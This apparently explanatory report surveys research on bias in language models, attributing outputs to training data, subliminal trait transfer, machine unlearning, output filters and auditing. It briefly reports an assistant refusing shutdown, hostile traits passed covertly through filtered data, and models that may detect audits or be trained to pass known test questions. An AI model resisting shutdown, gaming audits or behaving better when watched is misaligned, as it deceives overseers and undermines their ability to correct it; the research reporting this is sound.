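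"Language (Technology) Is Power" reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that many never explained what they meant by "bias". About 16% gave only vague reasons for their concern, or none. Researchers used "racial bias" both for programs that scored sentences differently when they contained African American names and for programs that rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first kind of program may harm the people a text mentions, while the second may harm the people who wrote it.

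Thirty of the papers cited unfair allocation as a concern, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Others measured stereotypes and assumed that these would affect CV screening. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why. They don't conclude that stereotypes matter less. Several later studies have tested decisions directly, though mostly in invented scenarios.

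### How a model can exaggerate a skew

Suppose 70% of the sentences about a job use "he" and 30% use "she", and a model has learned these proportions exactly. If the software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, 70% of its stories about that job will use "he". If it always picks the most likely word, all of them will, even though the data and the model are the same.

Most chatbots fall somewhere in between, depending on a setting called temperature, written τ. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

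P(he) = 0.7<sup>1/τ</sup> / (0.7<sup>1/τ</sup> + 0.3<sup>1/τ</sup>)

| Temperature | Stories that say "he" |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 99% |
| Close to 0 | 100% |

In practice, sampling settings such as temperature can have only a small effect on bias. For *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues generated more than three million long-form texts about 220 occupations with OLMo, an early open model from Ai2, and its post-trained versions. They compared temperatures of 1.0 and 0.7 and two other ways of choosing words. These settings and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in how often the texts were about women.

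*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested the smaller Olmo 3 model at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and found a clearer effect, with lower temperatures producing more stories about women. This fits the formula, because a low temperature makes the likelier option even more likely, and the model already favoured women for most of the jobs tested.

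### The text, the workforce or parity

Whether 70% is wrong depends on the standard. Suppose men hold 60% of the jobs in question. A model that writes "he" 70% of the time matches its training text, but its figure is ten percentage points too high compared with the workforce and twenty too high compared with an even split. A developer could edit the corpus until 60% of the sentences used "he", and the model would then match both its text and the workforce, but not an even split. No corpus can make a model meet all three standards unless men and women hold the jobs in equal numbers.

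The workforce standard also requires choosing a country and year. Both research teams used American labour statistics, and Gadhia and colleagues emphasise that they treat these as a reference point, not a target for models to match.

Thaler and colleagues compared OLMo with all three standards. In a sample of its pretraining corpus, women were the majority in only 28 of the 220 occupations, and in most occupations their share was below their share of the workforce. The pretrained model wrote about women even less often than the corpus did. After training on example answers, the share of women in its writing came closer to their share of the workforce. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, it overrepresented women relative to the workforce in most occupations.

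The table gives the average distance from an even split, in percentage points.

| Type of job | Corpus | Pretrained model | After example answers | After answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 31 | 38 | 1 | 20 |
| Construction and extraction | 37 | 43 | 28 | 23 |
| Administrative support | 10 | 12 | 24 | 31 |
| Healthcare support | 1 | 2 | 25 | 37 |
| All occupations | 25 | 35 | 21 | 25 |

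Training on example answers made women more common in most kinds of job, which almost eliminated the gender imbalance for engineers but created one for healthcare assistants. The healthcare result moved further from parity but may have moved closer to the actual workforce, since women hold most caring jobs in the United States.

A model trained on accurate data can still treat people unfairly. Suppose 85% of engineers are men and every page about them is true. A model that learned to associate engineering with men could still mark down a woman's application, even though the proportion of men in the job has nothing to do with her ability.

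Standards for decisions conflict in a similar way. *AI Insights*, the UK government guidance, warns that a standard requiring equal outcomes across groups often conflicts with one requiring equal error rates. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job that requires a certificate. Sixty in one group have it and forty in the other, perhaps because the second group's schools rarely teach the course. An employer who interviews everyone with the certificate makes no errors but interviews 60% of one group and 40% of the other. To interview fifty from each, the employer would have to turn away ten qualified people and interview ten unqualified ones.

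The guidance calls bias in language models "fundamentally unavoidable" because human writing contains it. In the example, bias is also unavoidable because better data would not settle which standard the employer should use. The guidance recommends that organisations record the trade-offs they considered and who approved them, so that others can challenge the choice.

### Prejudice against a dialect

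*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest real evidence to the hiring case. The researchers adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers. They gave models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up" in African American English and its standard equivalent. The models had to continue a phrase like "a person who says this tends to be", with no mention of race in the text, and the researchers compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

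They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 2,019 such pairs and on unpaired tweets. The adjectives the models linked to African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded among Americans since 1933. The models also matched writers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs.

In hypothetical trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had already been found guilty of murder, they imposed a death sentence rather than life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court would decide a case on such evidence, so the figures show that dialect can affect a decision but don't measure how much it would affect a real verdict.

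The rarity of African American English in training data is not enough to explain the models' prejudice. Larger models predicted text in the dialect better than smaller ones did, but their stereotypes were stronger. The models' responses to texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not account for the result either.

To see what post-training had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback and may have changed in other ways. They rated the adjectives each model was most likely to use from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). For direct questions about African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. For texts in African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be chance. Someone who asked only the direct questions would have concluded that the problem was largely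 solved.

*Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same method but found negative associations in all the models it tested, even when the questions named African Americans.

### Newer models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for dialect bias. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts that existed in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to label the African American English version as professional, with an average gap of 77 percentage points. The average gap was 69 points for whether the writer seemed educated and about 30 for whether they seemed hireable.

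The hireability figure is the most relevant to the rejected applicant. A "no" to the question about professional tone may partly reflect convention, since many human readers would expect standard English in a formal text, though Törnberg argues that nothing in the dialect itself justifies the penalty. The test used only 15 pairs of self-introductions for most questions, and the dialect versions were constructed from a list of grammatical features. The results are strong evidence that the prejudice persists in newer models, but they don't measure its size precisely.

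Names had the opposite effect. When Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography, all 19 models rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with white names. The average advantage over white names was 8 points for Arab names and 3 points for Black names. He suggests that developers corrected for names because auditors often test them, and that they overcorrected. Nobody has tested that explanation. An employer who tested a model only by changing names would find no penalty for minority applicants, and might miss a large one for dialect.

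The way an employer uses the model also affects how much bias it shows. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to rate tweets from one to five on 12 traits. The gap in ratings between dialects was larger when the models saw both versions of a tweet together than when they rated each alone. The invented chain of shops scores applications individually. If it asked the model to rank them against each other, the penalty might be larger.

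The bias also grew when the prompt named the dialect, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contrary to Hofmann's 2024 findings. The two results may be compatible, because developers have trained models to speak well of groups of people like the one named in Hofmann's direct questions. That training may not have covered prompts that name a way of writing, as Kondapally's did.

These studies do not prove that the prejudice came from the training data, because they compared finished models and did not train one model with the suspected text and another without it. Hofmann and colleagues argue that the data is the source, pointing out that the web contains mocking imitations of African American English. They say that filters and human feedback remove much of the open racism, but that developers take no comparable steps against the subtler kind. The argument is plausible, and it would explain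 why models from nine organisations share the fault, since they all learn largely from the web.

### Political leaning

Researchers have measured political leaning in the data and the models. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training text of three open models and used two language models to classify the documents by political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios ranging from 1.66:1 to about 6.3:1. Most documents leaned neither way. In Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, 3.8% leaned left and 2.2% leaned right.

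The sorting software makes mistakes and may itself be politically biased. On a test set of news articles, it recognised 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance could be larger. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets showed an imbalance in the same direction. These ratios are not a skew in the strict sense, because they compare left with right rather than comparing the data with a stated population, such as a country's voters. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend an even balance, noting that giving every opinion equal room could include defences of Nazism.

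They then compared the positions in the data with the models' own positions on eight issues, including migration and welfare. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the data's position is

(S − O) / (S + O)

The data's position on a policy runs from −1, when all the documents oppose it, to 1, when all support it. Each model's position comes from its responses to 239 statements from European voting guides, each presented 2,160 times. The positions of the data and the models had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

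Each correlation rests on only eight issues, which limits how well it can show that the data caused the models' positions. The four pretraining datasets also agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association, not proof of cause. The experiment in which Waight and colleagues trained a model on Chinese state news is better evidence that political text in training data can change a model's political answers.

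The pretrained version of Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as the final model on each issue, so post-training didn't create the leaning. The post-training data had a smaller share of political documents than the pretraining data (about 2.5%, compared with 5.4%), but it was more one-sided. In the example answers, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one.

### Experiments that changed the data

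The most direct way to test whether data causes a bias is to change the data and train again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with two sizes of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They gave the models sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person the pronoun referred to. A biased model gets the answer right only when the pronoun fits the stereotype for the job.

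The team took a copy of each model from early in pretraining. In the next stretch of training text, they found the documents that mentioned jobs for which the model showed gender bias. They changed the pronouns in those documents to the less stereotypical gender, so that "he" became "she" for jobs that men mostly hold, and repeated that stretch of training. For comparison, they also repeated it with the original text. Training on the altered text reduced the bias in both models, for jobs associated with men and with women.

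This is good evidence of cause, because everything else in the training stayed the same. The experiment covers a short stretch of training, so it doesn't show how long the improvement would last, though the team notes that an earlier experiment with pronouns late in pretraining had a similar result. Some bias remained, and Nadkarni and colleagues don't claim that pronouns near job titles are the only cause.

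A developer can't safely predict a model's bias from one general feature of its training data. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) compared Llama 2 with Latxa, a version of it trained further on Basque, a language without grammatical gender. The researchers expected Latxa's job recommendations to depend less on gender. Instead, when the person was in the United States, Latxa's recommendations were up to four times as far from an even distribution as Llama 2's. Latxa had started from a mostly English model and the researchers questioned it in English, so the comparison shows little about the effect of Basque text itself.

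### Bias from post-training and raters

The best evidence that bias can change after pretraining also concerns gender. Gadhia and colleagues asked four successive versions of Olmo 3 for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the worker's gender. Each stage of post-training made the worker more likely to be a woman. The odds were 2.31 times those of the pretrained model after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on answer pairs and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the pretrained model wrote about women in half its stories about a job, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to 76%.

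The rise from stage to stage is less certain than the overall shift, because the margins of error overlap. The pretrained model can't follow instructions, so it received a different kind of prompt, and some of the initial jump may come from the wording. But for all except the most male-dominated jobs, the models wrote about women more often than their share of the American workforce. The stereotypes also remained, with secretaries still far more likely than carpenters to be women.

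The team searched the 2.1 million example answers for an explanation. Words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and mentions of the 15 jobs were mostly male. Neither count explains the shift, but the data could still be the cause, because training doesn't always push a model towards the most common words in a dataset.

In the answer pairs that Thaler and colleagues examined for the older OLMo model, the preferred answers leaned towards men by an average of 12.8% and the rejected answers by 20.4%. Training on pairs makes a model more like the preferred answers and less like the rejected ones, so it could push the model towards women even though both sets mention men more. An auditor who only counted words in that dataset would expect the opposite.

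The people who label data can also introduce bias. Blodgett and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which people labelled tweets as offensive or not. Those who had first received information about dialect were significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African American English as offensive. Because the labels depended partly on what people had been told, a model trained on them would learn from those people's judgement as well as from the tweets.

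### System prompts

A deployer can introduce bias without any training, through the system prompt. This is text containing instructions that the developer or deployer adds before the user's text, usually without showing it to the user. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested how six commercial models responded to information about the user's identity. They named one of 50 groups either in the system prompt ("You are talking to" a member of the group) or in the user's message ("I am" a member), then asked the model to describe all 50.

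In five of the six models, the negativity of the descriptions varied more with the user's identity when the system prompt stated that identity than when the user's message did. The difference was largest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model wrote that centrists help to preserve inequality and the exploitation of workers. When the user's message did so, the model described centrists as typically middle-class people who value pragmatism.

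The models' rankings also changed. The team asked the models to rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. When the system prompt described the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated African American English and swapped the second and third patients in its ranking.

Neumann and colleagues attribute these differences to the position of the information, but the wording also differed. Only the system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way "that stays true to the nature of this identity", which could account for much of the effect. The experiment is still good evidence that a hidden instruction can change how a model describes people and ranks their needs. In the hiring case, the shops may have written such an instruction themselves, and it would not appear in the developer's training data.

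### What changing the data has fixed

General cleaning of training data has done little to remove bias. Ceron and colleagues compared pretraining datasets that had been filtered differently and found that they all leaned the same way on all eight political issues, though some more strongly than others. Filters can also make a skew worse, as C4's word list did for African American English.

Targeted changes have worked better, at least on the behaviour they target. Swapping pronouns reduced stereotypes about jobs. To reduce dialect bias, Kondapally and colleagues trained models to give the same scores to the dialect and standard English versions of a tweet, using the model's own score for the standard English version as the correct answer for both. In a small Llama model, this narrowed the gaps in ratings of intelligence, politeness and three other traits. But the improvement was inconsistent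 when the model compared the two versions side by side, and the bias remained strong when the prompt named the dialect.

*AI Insights* is more optimistic. It rates further training on text from underrepresented groups as highly effective and states that 30,000 examples are enough to reduce bias scores significantly. That may be true of the scores, but the benefit to the rejected applicant would depend on whether the examples included the applicant's dialect and whether anyone then tested the model on job applications, in the same way and with the same system prompt that the shops use.

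## Tracing an output to its sources, and removing what was learned

The pronoun experiment with OLMo 2 gave good evidence of cause because the researchers changed some of the training text and retrained the model. The councillor would need the same kind of evidence. A page in the corpus that makes the false accusation is a likely source, but the model might have produced the accusation without it.

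Attribution means finding which training examples caused a given output. Researchers usually define an example's effect as how the output would have changed if the developer had left that example out and otherwise trained the model in the same way. If a chatbot gives a false sentence a probability of 2%, and would have given it 0.5% without a certain page in its training data, that page made the sentence four times as likely.

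At 56 days a run, retraining Olmo 3 without each of its 3.87 billion pretraining documents in turn would take nearly 600 million years. Testing a single suspected page takes only one extra run, but that is still a lot of computing for one complaint. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) also point out in *MAGIC* that training twice on the same data can produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the text are partly random. The company would have to hold these fixed, or repeat the runs several times, to separate the page's effect from chance.

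### Estimating influence without retraining

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to estimate such changes from the finished result. In the form that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) use in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the influence of a training example z on an output is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z, θ)

The symbols have these meanings:

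- θ is the full list of the model's parameters after training.
- L(z, θ) is the model's error on example z, and ∇L(z, θ) lists how much that error would change if each parameter rose slightly. Training on z pushes the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
- H, called the Hessian, records how steeply the average error on all the training data curves upwards as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H<sup>−1</sup>, shrinks any change that the rest of the data would resist.
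- f(θ) measures the output in question, for example as the logarithm of the false sentence's probability, and ∇f(θ) lists how much it would change with each parameter. The T means that the calculation multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results.

With N training examples, removing z should change f by about −I(z)/N.

The formula works well on simple problems. For example, suppose a model has one parameter and learns the average of 100 numbers. The average is 50, and one of the numbers is 149. If the error is half the squared difference, then ∇L for that number is 50 − 149 = −99, and both H and ∇f are 1, so its influence is 99. The formula predicts that removing the number would lower the average by 0.99, to 49.01, which is close to the actual average of the other 99 numbers, 49.

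The formula assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of error. Language models don't meet this assumption, because developers stop training before that point and many different sets of parameters fit the data about equally well. For a model with 32 billion parameters, H would also have about 10<sup>21</sup> entries, far too many to calculate, so researchers use approximations.

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, they looked for the training texts that had most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only had words in common with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

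No single text had much influence on an output. An influence of 0.1 on the researchers' scale means that one more copy of a text would make the output about a tenth more likely, and higher values were rare. A text had almost no influence if the phrases resembling the answer came before those resembling the question. The researchers searched only part of the corpus and left out post-training. They checked their estimates against the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model, because retraining it would have cost too much.

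### How far to trust the estimates

Researchers have since tested influence estimates on cases with known answers. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained models further on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, then tested whether influence methods could identify which examples had led to a harmful reply. Models trained only on the harmless examples almost never gave such replies, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible. When 8% of the examples were harmful, three influence methods ranked a harmful example first at most 7.3% of the time for Llama 2 and 21.2% for Mistral. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the texts, did so at least 96% of the time for both models.

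In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined why the methods fail. They taught a model invented facts, so that only their own documents could be the source. One popular method found about 90% of the source documents when each fact appeared in one document, but under 10% when it appeared in fifty. The method averaged its estimates over whole documents, so irrelevant words outweighed the few that stated the fact. The share of sources found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points when they counted only the highest-scoring words and changed the error measure so that words the model already predicts confidently still count. These changes were small for such a large gain, so some of the earlier failures probably came from poor implementation and not from the idea itself. Even so, an ordinary keyword search did well throughout.

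Ilyas and Engstrom got better results by calculating the influence function exactly, working back through every step of training. When they removed a random 1% of the examples used to post-train a two-billion-parameter model, their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual effects, while older methods did no better than guessing. But post-training uses much less text than pretraining, and predicting the effect of removing 1% of it is easier than picking out one page among billions.

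*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the councillor's problem. It covers pretraining, though only of small models. The team trained models with and without the sentences that linked two names, such as Paris and France, and selected the facts that a model knew only if it had seen those sentences. Then they checked whether influence functions found the sentences. Of the ten sentences ranked highest for each fact, at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in Wikipedia contained both names. With one of the better methods, two-thirds of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the names. Such sentences may well have helped the model learn the fact, but they don't state it. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on these estimates could lead to "unwarranted blame".

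Methods also give conflicting results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their claim. A company that wanted to blame a stranger's website for the accusation could try several methods and report only the one that best supported this. A court or regulator should therefore ask which other methods the company tried.

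### Matching the words

Text matching avoids these estimates. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from one of Ai2's models with all 4.6 trillion tokens of the model's training data in about four and a half seconds. It is fast because the team sorted the text in advance, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest passages in the answer that occur word for word in the data, and keeps those that are long or contain unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how many words they share with the whole conversation. For most web pages, users can see the original address.

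Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true. A common phrase may match thousands of documents, none of which made any difference on its own. Matching also misses sources that say the same thing in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when researchers changed variable names in computer code, the tool found only short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer came first.

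### What the councillor could find out

If a web page contains the chatbot's sentence word for word, a tool like OLMoTrace would find the page in seconds, and the councillor would know which page to pursue. If the page accuses the councillor of "pocketing kickbacks" and the chatbot said "convicted of taking bribes", the tool might return only pages about other people's convictions. A search for the councillor's name would still find the page with the accusation.

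Influence functions could point to pages that don't mention the councillor, such as reports on the trials of other local politicians, so the councillor could not safely accuse anybody based on those results. If the company had kept a copy of the model from just before the part of training that included the suspected page, it could get stronger evidence by repeating that part without the page, as the pronoun researchers did. This would show the page's effect at that stage, though later training might have weakened or strengthened it.

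If the model put the accusation together from accurate reports about other people, no attribution method could name a culprit, but the company would still have to explain its model's answer. For the purpose of holding the company to account, I think a name search and honest records would usually be worth more than a precise estimate of each page's influence. (Whether an outsider could prove that a page was in the data at all is a separate problem.)

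### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of this assumes that people would recognise the responsible text if they read it. Experiments on subliminal learning show that they may not if another model wrote it.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained more than numbers and punctuation, then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. After this training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such change.

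Worse traits passed on in the same way. One teacher model had become hostile after training on insecure computer code. The team removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output, but a student trained on the rest still gave harmful or hostile answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers. It also made slightly more false statements on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. When the student's training text was correct reasoning about school mathematics, about 8% of its answers were hostile, and some recommended murder.

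The proposed explanation is that teacher and student start with the same parameters. Training the teacher to have a trait shifts many of those parameters slightly, which slightly changes everything it writes, including numbers. A student trained to imitate the numbers shifts its parameters in a similar direction and picks up the trait. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this for a single small step of training. They also looked for hidden references to the traits, by hand and with a language model, and found none that could explain the results.

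Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model that favored dolphins paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. A student model trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. When the sentences were negative about dolphins, the increase was still 18 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tested.

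Researchers disagree about how similar the two models must be. Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer only between models with the same or closely matched origins, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between an Olmo model and one from the Qwen family. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between small models with different starting weights, data or designs, though it was usually much weaker. Among the students that clearly picked up the trait, the typical increase was 35 percentage points when the models were identical and 0.8 when their starting weights and the order of their training data both differed. Tang and colleagues also saw the effect when they trained all the parameters,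 which answers the objection in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), whose title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

Reading web text for errors is still useful, since anyone who knows the right date can spot a wrong one. But these experiments mean that a developer can't show that machine-written training text is safe by reading or labelling it, especially if an earlier version of the same model wrote it. If that earlier version marked down the rejected applicant's dialect, its successor might learn to do the same from worked answers about arithmetic. None of these studies tested that, but the possibility is a good reason to record which model wrote each text and to test that model for bias. Gisler and colleagues suggest much the same.

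Software may detect things in training data that human readers can't. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a program that searches for the instruction that would make a set of training examples most probable. Given only number sequences from teacher models that favored a particular animal, the program produced an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Like the other methods in this section, it needs the training data, so outsiders can't use it on a secret corpus.

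### Removing what a model has learned

If the company accepts that the accusation is false, the councillor will want it removed from the model, whatever right to correction the law provides. Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data or knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods meant to remove knowledge from those meant only to stop the model from showing it.

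Exact unlearning produces a model that the developer could have obtained if the deleted data had never been in the corpus. The simplest way to remove a page is to delete it and retrain the model, but few developers would do that for one complaint. Retraining takes less computation if the developer has already split the corpus into, say, 100 parts, trained a separate model on each and combined their answers. Deleting a page then means retraining only one of the 100 models. But each model learns from only 1% of the text, which would make it much worse at most things.

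Even exact unlearning removes only a page's influence, so the model may still produce the statement that was on it. The Wikipedia model that Sindlinger and colleagues trained on the full text had learned roughly 660 of the facts they tested. They then trained another model without the sentences that contained both names in a fact, or just one of them if that name was fairly rare. This model still learned about 400 of the 660 facts. The filter may have missed some sentences, and the model could have inferred other facts from related text. The councillor's accusation could survive in the same way if the model had inferred it from reports about other people.

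Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. The simplest method runs training in reverse, adjusting the parameters to reduce

R − λF

where F is the model's error on the text it should forget, R is its error on text it should keep, and λ sets the balance between them. Since F is the negative logarithm of a probability, it has no upper limit, and pushing it too far damages the rest of the model. Other methods train the model to prefer a different answer, such as "I don't know", or alter the internal representations linked to a subject.

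A good test has to check that the model has lost the target knowledge and kept everything else. Researchers often teach a model new facts first and then try to remove them. This guarantees there is something to forget, but *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that the extra training also changes the model's existing knowledge. Facts added in this last round of training may also be easier to remove than facts the model absorbed from scattered pages during pretraining.

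Recent results on unlearning are discouraging. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six common methods on three models. Much of the "forgotten" knowledge came back when the researchers emphasised the key words in a question, without changing the model's parameters. Methods that removed knowledge more thoroughly tended to ruin the model's general abilities, because they penalised every word in the target text, including ordinary words the model needs elsewhere. The paper also notes that a little further training can often bring the knowledge back.

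*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered private information from the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. For example, a model might no longer state someone's phone number but still give the correct digits unusually high scores. Anyone who has downloaded a model can see these scores. According to Hohensinner and colleagues, there is also no general way to erase data that a developer included by mistake.

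How much this matters depends on the harm. A phone number is still exposed if one determined person can extract it. The councillor mainly needs the chatbot to stop repeating the accusation to ordinary users, and suppression might be enough for that. But if emphasising a word or two can bring back a suppressed answer, a user could do it by accident. The company would have to test many phrasings, and repeat the tests after every update. It might also face thousands of removal requests, and Ren and colleagues list handling successive removals as an unsolved problem.

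### Blocking the answer instead

An output filter is separate software that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks or replaces any that break a rule. It leaves the model unchanged. The company could add a rule about the councillor within hours, test it, and withdraw it if it causes trouble. The company wouldn't need to know where the accusation came from, so the filter would work equally well whether the model copied it or made it up.

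The rule is hard to write. If it blocks only the original sentence, a paraphrase or a translation will get through. If it blocks the councillor's name, the chatbot can't discuss the councillor's actual record, or anyone else with the same name. A second language model could check whether each answer accuses the councillor of a crime. This would catch more wordings, but the model would sometimes be wrong.

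A filter is probably the best immediate remedy for the councillor, and the company could also have the chatbot search for accurate pages before it answers. But the accusation remains in the model's parameters, and the filter protects the councillor only in products that use it. If the company also sells access to the unfiltered model, another firm's chatbot could repeat the accusation.

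## What an auditor can establish with and without the data

An output filter can block the accusation against the councillor even if nobody knows where it came from. An auditor might likewise ignore the training data and test only the model's outputs, as a driving examiner tests how a candidate drives without asking which books they learned from. A model affects people only through its outputs, so testing enough of them should reveal any fault that matters. If that is right, step 4 of the argument fails, and it matters little that most training data is secret.

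A model is in some ways easier to examine than a person, because an auditor can ask it the same question a thousand times, then change one word and ask again, without the earlier attempts affecting its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which means permission to give a model inputs and see its outputs. These outputs are more direct evidence of how the model behaves than documents describing it.

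### Changing one thing at a time

In a paired-prompt test, the auditor sends the model two inputs that differ in one respect and compares the outputs. Hofmann and colleagues varied the dialect, and Törnberg varied the names.

In the hiring case, suppose an auditor takes 400 real applications, rewrites each in the minority dialect without changing its content, and has the model score both versions. The standard English version scores 2 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error is 2/√400, or 0.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 2.2 points.

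This would prove that the dialect lowers the score, because nothing else, including the applicants' experience, differs within a pair. The auditor does not need the training data for this test, but the test would not show why the model penalises the dialect.

The auditor should also look at decisions, since an average may not show who loses out. Applicants need a seven to get an interview. If 30% of them would score seven or eight in standard English, a two-point penalty puts those people below the cutoff, while anyone who would have scored nine or ten still gets an interview.

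Companies run such tests themselves. Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, reviewed ten reports by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic on tests of their own models, and counted 23 bias evaluations. In one, Anthropic used real applicants' data to ask a model whether a law school should admit a student, and then changed the student's race from Black to white. But in 17 of the 23, the companies assumed to some degree that the user was hostile, or set out to provoke a biased answer. One example prompt asked for jokes about a Muslim man in a wheelchair.

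Ordinary requests can also expose bias. Shieh and Monroe-White cite an experiment in which a model wrote CVs for people with different names. The model gave women less work experience than men, and gave no one with a Black name an engineering job. The company reports cover older models such as Llama 2 and Claude 3, so developers may test ordinary uses more now.

### What questions alone can miss

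The 400 pairs work because the auditor already suspects a problem with that dialect. An auditor who had never heard of it would not test it. Bender and colleagues point out that an auditor must know in advance which social categories matter, and that these differ between cultures. Auditors often start from the categories in American law.

Testing every group doesn't solve the problem either. Fifty traits make 1,225 possible pairs, such as being both old and an immigrant. At the usual 5% significance threshold, an auditor who tests 100 groups that the model treats fairly will find apparent bias against about five of them by chance. Repeating those five tests on new prompts would rule out most of the false positives, but no similar check would reveal bias against groups the auditor left out.

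Some audits also depend on software to judge the answers. Scores from one to ten need no interpretation, but an auditor can't read 100,000 stories to check whether they demean somebody. Shieh and Monroe-White give an example in which software for detecting toxic language wrongly flagged a person's account of several men shouting a racial slur at a relative. An auditor relying on such a tool could conclude that a model that discusses racism is more harmful than one that avoids the subject.

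An audit's results also depend on how the auditor words the inputs, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Kondapally and colleagues, for example, found a larger dialect gap when they showed models both versions of a tweet together. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Sending real applications through the shops' own software makes both problems less likely, because the test then resembles ordinary use.

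Rare faults are the hardest to find. Suppose a model makes a serious false accusation in one of every 100,000 answers. The chance that an auditor sees none in n random prompts is (1 − 1/100,000)<sup>n</sup>. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must fall to 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99999) ≈ 299,600

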